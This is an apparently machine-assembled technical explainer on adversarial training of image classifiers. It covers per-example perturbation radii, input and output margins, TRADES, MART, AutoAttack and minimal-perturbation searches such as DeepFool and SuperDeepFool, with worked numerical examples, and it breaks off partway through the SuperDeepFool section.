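# Per-example perturbation radii in adversarial training and the search for minimal perturbations

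## What does the perturbation radius do in adversarial training?

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel it, often without a person seeing any difference. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by generating such altered images during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. The perturbation radius, written $\varepsilon$, is the limit on how large the changes can be. Standard adversarial training uses the same radius for every training image, but some newer methods choose it separately for each one.

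A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$ (for an image, its pixel values) and computes $K$ scores $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, called logits, one for each class. The highest score gives the predicted label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The decision boundary of the correct class $y$ is the set of inputs where the score of $y$ equals the highest of the other scores. An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong, where the perturbation $\delta$ is so small that the true label should not change.

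Two norms are common measures of the size of a perturbation $\delta$. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|$. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ contains every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. In two dimensions, the $L_2$ ball is a disc and the $L_\infty$ ball is a square.

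*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses radii of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The two radii are not comparable. Moving all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ radius. But an $L_2$ perturbation of 0.5 on a single coordinate moves it about sixteen times as far as the $L_\infty$ radius allows.

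Croce and colleagues take these radii from earlier work, which set them by judgement so that any perturbation in the ball should leave the image's true label unchanged. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, cite the empirical observation that typical radii are much smaller than the distance between images of different classes. The radius also has a hard upper limit, because an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell them apart.

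### One training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For $n$ training examples the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $L$ is the loss, normally the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which grows as the probability $p_y$ of the correct class falls. The inner maximisation searches the ball for the perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

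Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). In its $L_\infty$ form the attack starts from a random perturbation inside the ball and then repeats

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon=8$, both on the 0–255 scale. Without the projection, seven steps could move a pixel 14 units, well past the limit of 8.

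After the last step, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed image and updates the weights as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are not smooth and PGD is not exact, so the justification is partly empirical and rests on experiments by Mądry and colleagues in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that gradient methods would rarely find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

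The radius sets how much resistance the model must learn, and learning it lowers accuracy on clean images. In those 2017 experiments, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training. After adversarial training at $\varepsilon=8$, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at the same radius was 45.8%. The protection may not extend far beyond the training radius. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded the training radius of 0.3. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, describe the choice of radius as a dilemma, because too small a radius leaves the model without robustness and too large a radius reduces its accuracy.

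Giving each example its own radius changes one symbol in the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_i} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The training step now draws the random start from a ball of radius $\varepsilon_i$ and projects the perturbation back into that ball. The weight update has the same form as before. An example with $\varepsilon_i=0$ receives ordinary clean training, and setting all the $\varepsilon_i$ equal recovers fixed-radius training.

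A step size $\alpha$ that suits one radius may not suit another, however. Seven steps of size 2 cannot move a pixel from its original value to the edge of a ball of radius 16, while in a ball of radius 1 a single step of that size moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to an edge. When $\varepsilon_i$ depends on the model, the ball that PGD searches also changes as the weights change, unlike in fixed-radius training. This happens in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024), which computes $\varepsilon_i$ from the model's own predictions. The individual radii are used only in training, and a standard robustness test still applies one radius to every test image.

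### Input margin and output margin

A natural basis for choosing $\varepsilon_i$ is how close the example lies to the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues define this distance as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong:

$$d(x,y)=\|\delta^*\|=\min\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\ge 0.$$

This is the input margin, and $\delta^*$ is the smallest successful perturbation. A tie counts as a success. If the classifier already gets $x$ wrong, the margin is zero because no perturbation is needed.

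The output margin is $f_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)$, the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Computing it takes one evaluation of the model. Fakorede and colleagues use the same difference with probabilities in place of raw scores, explaining that the exact distance to the boundary is hard to measure for a non-linear model. The output margin and the distance to the boundary are both positive for a correctly classified input and both zero at the boundary, but that alone doesn't make them interchangeable.

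A classifier with two inputs shows where they part. Let the score of the correct class be $2a+b-1$ and the score of the other class be 0. At the point $(1,1)$ the output margin is 2. The boundary is the line $2a+b=1$, and the distance to it depends on the norm:

- In $L_2$ the shortest route runs at right angles to the line. The perturbation is $(-0.8,-0.4)$, with length $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$.
- In $L_\infty$ both coordinates may move by the full amount at once. Lowering each by $t$ lowers the score by $3t$, so the boundary is $2/3\approx0.67$ away, at the point $(1/3,1/3)$.

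Doubling all the scores turns the first into $4a+2b-2$ and doubles the output margin at $(1,1)$ to 4. The boundary, every prediction and both distances stay the same. Using probabilities does not remove the problem, because the softmax output margin in this example still rises from about 0.76 to about 0.96.

For a linear classifier with two classes, output margin is proportional to distance from the decision boundary, with the same constant at every correctly classified point. A neural network has no such constant. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 at one image, and the lead shrinks by 10 per unit of distance along the shortest route to the boundary, so the boundary is 0.5 away. At another image the lead is 2 and shrinks by 1 per unit, so the boundary is 2 away. The first image has the larger output margin but is closer to the boundary.

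The scale of a model's scores can also weaken an attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 model with very large scores. Its cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow and the model looked robust. When they divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, the same attack did much more damage.

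### Two attack problems, and what AutoAttack measures

PGD as described above searches for the highest loss within a given radius. An attacker can instead search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. If both problems could be solved exactly, the second would be more informative, because its solution would give the input margin and so show whether the input is robust at any radius. An input withstands every attack of size $\varepsilon$ exactly when its margin is larger than $\varepsilon$. In practice the searches are approximate, and a successful attack of size 0.7 shows only that the margin is at most 0.7.

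The two problems also produce different training inputs. In the linear example with an $L_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon=1$, the loss in the ball is highest at $(0,0)$, where the score is $-1$, well inside the wrong region. A search for the smallest successful perturbation stops at $(1/3,1/3)$, on the boundary. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the loss is highest at $(0.5,0.5)$, where the score is still $+0.5$, so the model trains on an altered input that it already classifies correctly.

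Robustness benchmarks mostly use the fixed-radius problem. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs that are still labeled correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives an upper bound, since a weak attack misses some harmful perturbations and so overstates the model's robustness.

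AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is the usual way to tighten that bound. It runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step sizes, halving them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a loss that divides the output margin by another difference of scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
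- FAB, which works on the smallest-perturbation problem;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

On the CIFAR-10 model with the very large scores, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the four different attacks together. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and for 13 of them it was more than ten percentage points lower.

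AutoAttack measures only how many inputs survive at one stated radius, not how far the survivors are from the decision boundary. Raising the margin of many images from 9/255 to 20/255 would therefore not improve a model's score at 8/255. Croce and colleagues also restrict their leaderboard to deterministic models with usable gradients and no optimisation loop at prediction time, since standard attacks are less reliable on other models.

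### TRADES and MART

Many methods for choosing radii start from one of two modified training losses. The first is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It rests on a simple decomposition. Robust error, the share of inputs that some perturbation in the ball can make the classifier get wrong, equals the error on clean inputs plus the share of correctly classified inputs that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term:

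$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean input. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the perturbation changes the predicted probabilities. The weight $\beta$ (which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$) balances the two terms. Unlike the standard attack, the inner attack maximizes the change in the prediction without using the label. At the clean input that change and its gradient are both zero, so the attack has to start from a small random displacement.

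Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two terms with inputs on a line from 0 to 1 whose true label flips every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels makes no errors on clean inputs, but perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ can fool it everywhere. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. The conflict comes from how large the radius is relative to the spacing of the classes. With a radius a quarter as large, the accurate classifier would be robust on about half the inputs.

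On CIFAR-10, raising the weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 with the radius held at 0.031 (about 8/255) lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.53% to 50.64%. Changing the weight can therefore shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy substantially at a fixed radius, so methods of choosing radii are hard to compare if the weight differs as well. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.43% for their larger model under 1,000-step PGD, and AutoAttack later lowered the figure to 53.08% at the same radius.

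MART, from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, starts from the observation that a KL term of this kind helps robustness more when it acts on training images that the model gets wrong even without a perturbation. Its loss for one example is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big),$$

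where $x'$ is the altered image from ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, adds the penalty $-\log(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x'))$ to the usual loss, which pushes down the strongest wrong class. The last factor decides how much the KL term counts. An image whose correct class has probability 0.95 gets a factor of 0.05, and one at 0.10 gets 0.90, eighteen times as much.

MART thus treats examples differently but gives them all the same radius. In both losses, $\varepsilon$ is used only in the search for the altered image, so replacing it with $\varepsilon_i$ does not change the rest of the formula. Fakorede and colleagues use this substitution to add individual radii to standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

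## Do different training examples need different radii?

Giving each example its own radius takes a small change to the training objective. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) justified this change by arguing that robustness at the usual radius is impossible for some images.

Their example is a CIFAR-10 training image of a bird. They argue that some images within 8/255 of it show deer, although none of these is in the training set. Adversarial training trains the network to label every image within that distance "bird". A network that learns to do this will misclassify the deer images if they appear at test time, which lowers its clean accuracy. A clear photograph of a deer, far from any other class, could have a radius well above 8/255 without this loss. Balaji and colleagues conclude that 8/255 is too large for some images and needlessly small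 for others. They suggest that this explains why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, by their figures up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

Their direct evidence is visual. Their training method adjusts a stored radius for each image, and it gave small radii to many images that looked ambiguous to them. Perturbations of 16/255 made these images look like another class. Images with large radii changed little under the same attack.

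They also state the argument in a form that is easier to check, by saying that the balls around images of different classes overlap. Two balls of radius $\varepsilon$ overlap only if their centres are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, which is 16/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

### Distances between images of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances. For every training image they found the nearest training image with a different label, and for every test image the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest $L_\infty$ distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1, were:

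| Dataset | Usual radius $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is about 54/255 apart, so the perturbation balls around them would first meet at a radius of about 27/255. The corresponding calculation for the SVHN training set excludes three images: two identical ones with different labels and a very noisy one. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, has a few similar cases. No choice of radii can help when identical images have different labels, because no classifier can get both right even at radius zero.

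Yang and colleagues also prove that enough separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. If any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the closest image. Each image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation shorter than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label cannot change. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is about 0.106, more than three times the usual radius.

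This refutes the claim about overlap for the images in these datasets, apart from the few faulty ones. On CIFAR-10, no test image lies within 8/255 of a training image from another class, which also rules out the simplest explanation of the lost accuracy, that test deer, for example, fall inside a training bird's ball. If the fixed radius causes the loss, it must do so by shifting the decision boundary outside the balls.

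But the measurements cover only finite samples of collected images, while the theorem concerns every image a class can produce. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect close pairs to be rare in curated datasets. Separation by 54/255 in $L_\infty$ is also a weak requirement, because two photographs meet it if a single pixel value differs by that much. It doesn't tell us what a picture between them would show.

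Using the same radius for every example can force a classifier to mislabel some inputs, even when the training examples' balls don't overlap. Suppose inputs lie on a line, in steps of 1/255, and the true label is "deer" below 0 and "bird" above it. The training set contains a deer at −14 and a bird at 3. At radius 8, their balls run from −22 to −6 and from −5 to 11. A classifier can fit both by placing its boundary between −6 and −5, but it then labels the deer from −5 up to 0 as birds. If the bird's radius were 2, the boundary could lie anywhere from −6 to 1, which includes the correct position.

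Training also may not find a good classifier even when one exists. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that separated classes can still be misaligned, meaning that an image lies closer to an image of another class than to those of its own. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would mislabel such an image if it were not in the training set. Li and Li analyse a two-layer network on artificial data in which each class has a few strong features that resist perturbation and many weak ones that do not. The classes lie much further apart than the radius, yet ordinary training learns mainly the weak features. Adversarial training at a single radius corrects this in their model, so their result does not support using individual radii.

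### Perturbations that change the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small perturbations that change how a person would label an image. A network that keeps its original prediction after such a perturbation is wrong, even though a standard robustness test counts it as right.

The algorithm takes an MNIST test digit, finds the closest training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changes the test digit towards it within an $L_\infty$ limit. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The algorithm succeeded on 21 of 100 digits at a limit of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, the success rates were 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The algorithm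 clearly missed many label changes at 0.4, so its figures are best read as lower bounds.

MNIST images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. But about a fifth of the balls contained an image that people read as a different digit. The distance at which people start to read a different digit also varies between digits, which supports using individual radii.

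One of the models they tested was proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 images at that limit, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays correct under every perturbation up to 0.4.

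Models trained at 0.2 also did worse beyond their training radius, agreeing with people less often than an ordinary network did on label-changing images at 0.3 and above. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can fit such large radii because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, which leaves out many of the images people could label. When they added small rotations and shifts to the training attack, robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, and the models agreed with people more often.

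MNIST radii are very large compared with those used for colour photographs. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual radius, reliably fooled people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested human labelling at the usual radius of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled the team's best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 then tried to label the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, about 280 images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

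At the usual radius, the attack made roughly 3% of test images look like a different class and another 4% unrecognisable. The exact share is uncertain because only three raters, all from one team, judged the images, and an attack on a different model might change different images. Still, this result supports the infeasibility argument better than the overlap claim does, and it suggests that the problem affects a minority of images. Training attacks are weaker, but Bartoldson and colleagues show one case where the 10-step PGD attack used in training turned a horse into an image that could pass for a dog.

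Individual radii can solve only part of this problem. Tramèr and colleagues use a perturbation of $L_2$ length 19 to replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. A random perturbation of the same length is imperceptible. With a radius below 19, the model is no longer trained to label the pineapple "goldfinch", but it is also no longer trained to resist perturbations of length 19 that leave the bird recognizable.

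### Ambiguous and mislabelled training images

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked training images by the share of epochs (passes through the data) in which the network correctly labelled the attacked version. The lowest-ranked images often looked ambiguous or fitted their labels poorly, even before perturbation. Dong and colleagues inspected them and concluded that label errors alone did not explain the pattern.

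They then removed images and retrained from scratch at 8/255. Removing images at random quickly reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the lowest-ranked images first had little effect. Robust accuracy fell by less than 1% with up to 40% of CIFAR-10 removed, and rose slightly when only the very lowest-ranked images were removed. In ordinary training, the low-ranked half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than the high-ranked half.

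These results suggest keeping the difficult images in training but giving them a small radius, so that the network still learns from the clean versions. The experiments don't test this, because removing an image also removes its clean version. Dong and colleagues suspect the results arise because the balls around low-ranked images of different classes overlap, but Yang and colleagues' measurements rule that out for CIFAR-10 at this radius. A boundary that must pass between many balls could still be hard to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that in robust training generally, a boundary that separates all the balls may be more complex than an ordinary one.

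### The attacker's radius is the same for every image

A serious objection to varying the radius is that the attacker can change any test image by up to 8/255, whether or not it is ambiguous. Training an image at 4/255 seems to leave it undefended against perturbations between 4/255 and 8/255, while training it at 12/255 seems to waste effort on larger attacks that won't occur at test time. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the objection would be decisive for robust loss, because training every image at 8/255 would minimise the average loss under the test-time attack.

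The case for individual radii therefore depends on limited data and imperfect training, both of which matter a great deal in practice. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a radius of 0.031 resisted 10-step PGD on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that theory offers little reassurance about this gap, because classical results guarantee that the average objective generalises but not that the robustness requirements within it do.

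This gives a reason for radii above the test radius. If margins shrink between training and test images, a training margin of 12/255 may be what it takes to leave 8/255 on a similar test image. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove a related bound. With high probability, given enough data,

$$\text{test loss under attacks of size }\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{worst-case training loss with budget }\varepsilon+\sigma,$$

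where $\sigma$ is any positive number. The worst case on the right allows an adversary to move the training images within the budget and then to change how much weight different data receive, up to a set limit. The second allowance accounts for the training set being only a sample.

The bound supports some extra radius in training, but it doesn't show that a larger radius lowers test loss, because enlarging the budget also raises the right-hand side. Liu and colleagues warn that too large a budget may harm performance on clean data. They also trained models at 8/255 and attacked them at smaller radii. Under AutoAttack, standard adversarial training scored 41.6% at 8/255 and 53.3% at 6/255, while their method scored 44.1% and 55.1%. They take the results as support for the theorem, but any model does at least as well when the allowed perturbations shrink. A direct test would be to train models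 at several radii and attack them all at the same one. The theorem's budget also limits only how far images move on average across the dataset, so the adversary can move some further than others to raise the loss. It therefore gives no rule for choosing an individual image's radius.

The reason to train some images at radii below the test radius is that demanding unachievable robustness on one image can damage predictions on others. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that removed the training images the network struggled with. This did little harm to robustness on test images and reduced robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy under 10-step PGD fall from a best of 52.9% to 45.2% at the end. Dong and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared once they removed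 about 30% of the training images, starting with the lowest-ranked.

However, this improvement may not raise a model's benchmark score. The benchmark counts the original label as correct everywhere in the ball, so a model that recognises the deer image in the ball around the bird image is marked wrong.

A training algorithm has no access to where the true label changes, so it can only estimate the distance from an example to the model's own decision boundary. That distance can be short for two reasons. The image may be close to another class, in which case a smaller radius makes sense. Or the image may be clear but the model has not learned it yet, in which case a smaller radius removes the pressure to learn it.

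## How does a search find the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction?

Measuring an example's input margin, its distance to the decision boundary, means solving an optimisation problem. Let $m(x')$ be the output margin, the correct class's lead in score, at an input $x'$. In the form used by Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, the problem is essentially

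$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad m(x+\delta)\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

The condition on $m$ means the classifier misclassifies the altered image. The other condition keeps all $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm. Besides $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, some searches handle $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes, and $L_0$, the number of coordinates changed.

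Keeping pixel values within their valid range can make the shortest perturbation longer. For example, if an image has two pixels, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, and the margin is $3a+b-0.5$, the shortest $L_2$ perturbation without limits is $(-0.12,-0.04)$, of length 0.126, but it makes the first pixel negative. Clipping that pixel to 0 raises the margin to 0.06, so the classifier is right again. The shortest valid perturbation is $(-0.1,-0.1)$, of length 0.141. Stored images also allow only 256 levels per pixel, so a very small perturbation may no longer change the prediction after rounding.

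With two classes and a linear score, the misclassified inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a formula gives the one nearest the original input. A neural network's boundary bends and may come in separate pieces. The problem is then non-convex, so a perturbation that changes the prediction can be the shortest among similar ones without being the shortest overall.

For example, suppose the boundary is the ellipse $a^2/4+b^2=1$, the correct region is inside it, and the pixel limits don't apply. From the point $(0,0.1)$, the top of the ellipse is 0.9 away and the bottom is 1.1 away. The boundary points near the bottom are all more than 1.1 away, so a search that reaches the bottom and makes only small changes will stay there, even though the top is closer.

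There is no general formula for the shortest perturbation that changes a network's prediction, so practical methods improve a perturbation step by step. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that the length each method returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. The methods differ mainly in how they balance keeping the perturbation short against changing the prediction.

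### Running PGD at several radii

The simplest search runs PGD, the fixed-radius attack from ordinary adversarial training, at radii chosen by bisection. It keeps a lower radius at which PGD failed and an upper radius at which it succeeded, and runs PGD at the midpoint. The midpoint then replaces the upper radius if the attack succeeds and the lower radius if it fails.

Suppose the true $L_\infty$ margin of an image is 5.3/255 and the search starts with the range from 0 to 16/255. If PGD always finds a misclassified input when there is one, it succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255. These four runs narrow the margin to between 5/255 and 6/255, and each further run halves the range. Eight runs of 20 steps take 160 gradient computations and leave a range of 1/16 of a brightness step.

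The upper end of the interval is more reliable than the lower end. A success at 6/255 proves that the margin is at most 6/255, but a failure at 5/255 may only mean that PGD missed a perturbation that would have changed the prediction. If PGD had wrongly failed at 8/255, the search would have moved up to the range from 8/255 to 16/255 and never tested a smaller radius. Its final answer would have been at least 1.5 times the true margin.

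Bisection also assumes that an attack which succeeds at one radius will succeed at every larger one. That holds for a perfect attack, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, but not for a crude attack. The fast gradient sign method, for example, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's signs, and a long step can pass through a misclassified region and end beyond it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on some datasets this method failed to fool the network on some images even at a very large $\varepsilon$.

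*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) searched over $\varepsilon$ to get minimal perturbations from an iterative gradient-sign attack, then compared them with the results of its own method. This kind of search works with any norm that PGD can handle. It wastes computation because each run starts afresh and spends most of its steps raising the loss at a radius that the search will soon abandon. Ding and colleagues built AN-PGD, a related method that needs less computation, for use during training.

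Bisection takes much less computation when the direction of the perturbation is already known. Given one misclassified input, the search can test points on the straight line back to the original image, which requires model evaluations but no gradients. This finds where the line crosses the decision boundary, but doesn't establish whether a perturbation in another direction would be smaller.

### DeepFool: pretending the boundary is flat

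DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the gradient to choose both the direction and the length of each step. At the current point $x_i$ it replaces the margin with a linear approximation, for which the shortest route to the boundary has an exact formula. With two classes and the $L_2$ norm, the step is

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\frac{m(x_i)}{\|\nabla m(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x_i).$$

The step has length $m/\|\nabla m\|_2$, the margin divided by the rate at which it falls. If the classifier is linear, one step reaches the nearest boundary point. Otherwise, DeepFool makes another linear approximation at the new point and steps again, repeating until the prediction changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps.

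Take the same ellipse, but now let the correct region be outside it and start at $(2,2)$. The margin is $m(a,b)=a^2/4+b^2-1$ and its gradient is $(a/2,\,2b)$. At the start the margin is $1+4-1=4$, the gradient is $(1,4)$, and the gradient's squared length is 17. The first step is therefore

$$-\tfrac{4}{17}(1,4)\approx(-0.235,\,-0.941),$$

which leads to $(1.765,\,1.059)$. The linear approximation put the margin there at zero, but it is actually about 0.90, so DeepFool has to continue:

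| Steps taken | Point | Margin | Distance from $(2,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.000, 2.000) | 4.000 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.765, 1.059) | 0.900 | 0.970 |
| 2 | (1.614, 0.697) | 0.137 | 1.359 |
| 3 | (1.571, 0.623) | 0.006 | 1.442 |
| 4 | (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00001 | 1.446 |

The steps settle at about $(1.57,\,0.62)$, which is 1.446 from the start. The nearest point of the ellipse is about $(1.386,\,0.721)$, which is 1.419 from the start, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 2% longer than the smallest one.

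DeepFool misses the nearest point because its steps only drive the margin to zero, not because the problem is non-convex. The misclassified region is the inside of an ellipse, which is convex, so there is only one nearest point to $(2,2)$ and no other local minimum of the distance where a search could get stuck. Setting the margin to zero gives one equation in two unknowns, and every point on the ellipse solves it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the equation has 3,072 unknowns and a great many solutions, so a method like DeepFool usually finds some solution quickly.

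The perturbation to the nearest point must also be perpendicular to the boundary where the two meet. If it were slanted, moving its end point slightly along the boundary would shorten it. But the perpendicular direction depends on the gradient at the end point, which isn't known in advance. DeepFool uses the gradients at the points it passes through and, after the first step, ignores the starting point. In the example, its perturbation meets the boundary about 15 degrees off the perpendicular. Even a perpendicular perturbation isn't necessarily the smallest, as the bottom of the ellipse showed for the start at $(0,0.1)$.

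In the example, the points approach the boundary from the correct side but never quite cross it. For such cases, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which here moves the point just inside the ellipse. They describe the method as greedy and say it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, though its results are probably good approximations.

With more than two classes, DeepFool steps to the class boundary it estimates is closest. Let $y$ be the label the model gives the original image. For every other class $k$, the estimated distance to the boundary is the lead $f_y-f_k$ divided by the length of the gradient difference $\nabla f_k-\nabla f_y$. The closest boundary can change from step to step. Each step needs gradients for all the classes under consideration, so it takes far more computation with a thousand classes than with ten.

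Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also extend DeepFool to general $L_p$ norms. In $L_\infty$, DeepFool divides the lead by the sum of the absolute gradient entries and moves every coordinate by that amount. For the earlier linear classifier with score $2a+b-1$, one such step from $(1,1)$ covers $2/3$, the exact distance to the boundary. None of these steps accounts for the limits on pixel values.

### Turning the perturbation: SuperDeepFool and FAB

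Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, identified two faults in DeepFool's perturbations. Some are longer than they need to be in their direction, because DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may lie well past the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, many of the perturbations still changed the prediction after being shortened by several per cent. The second fault is that perturbations can meet the boundary at a slant, as in the ellipse example, and shortening alone can't correct that.

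Their method, SuperDeepFool, adds a step that turns the perturbation. It first runs DeepFool until it reaches a point $\tilde x$ on or past the boundary, and computes the gradient $w=\nabla m(\tilde x)$ there. It then returns to the original image $x_0$ and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x_0+\frac{(\tilde x-x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

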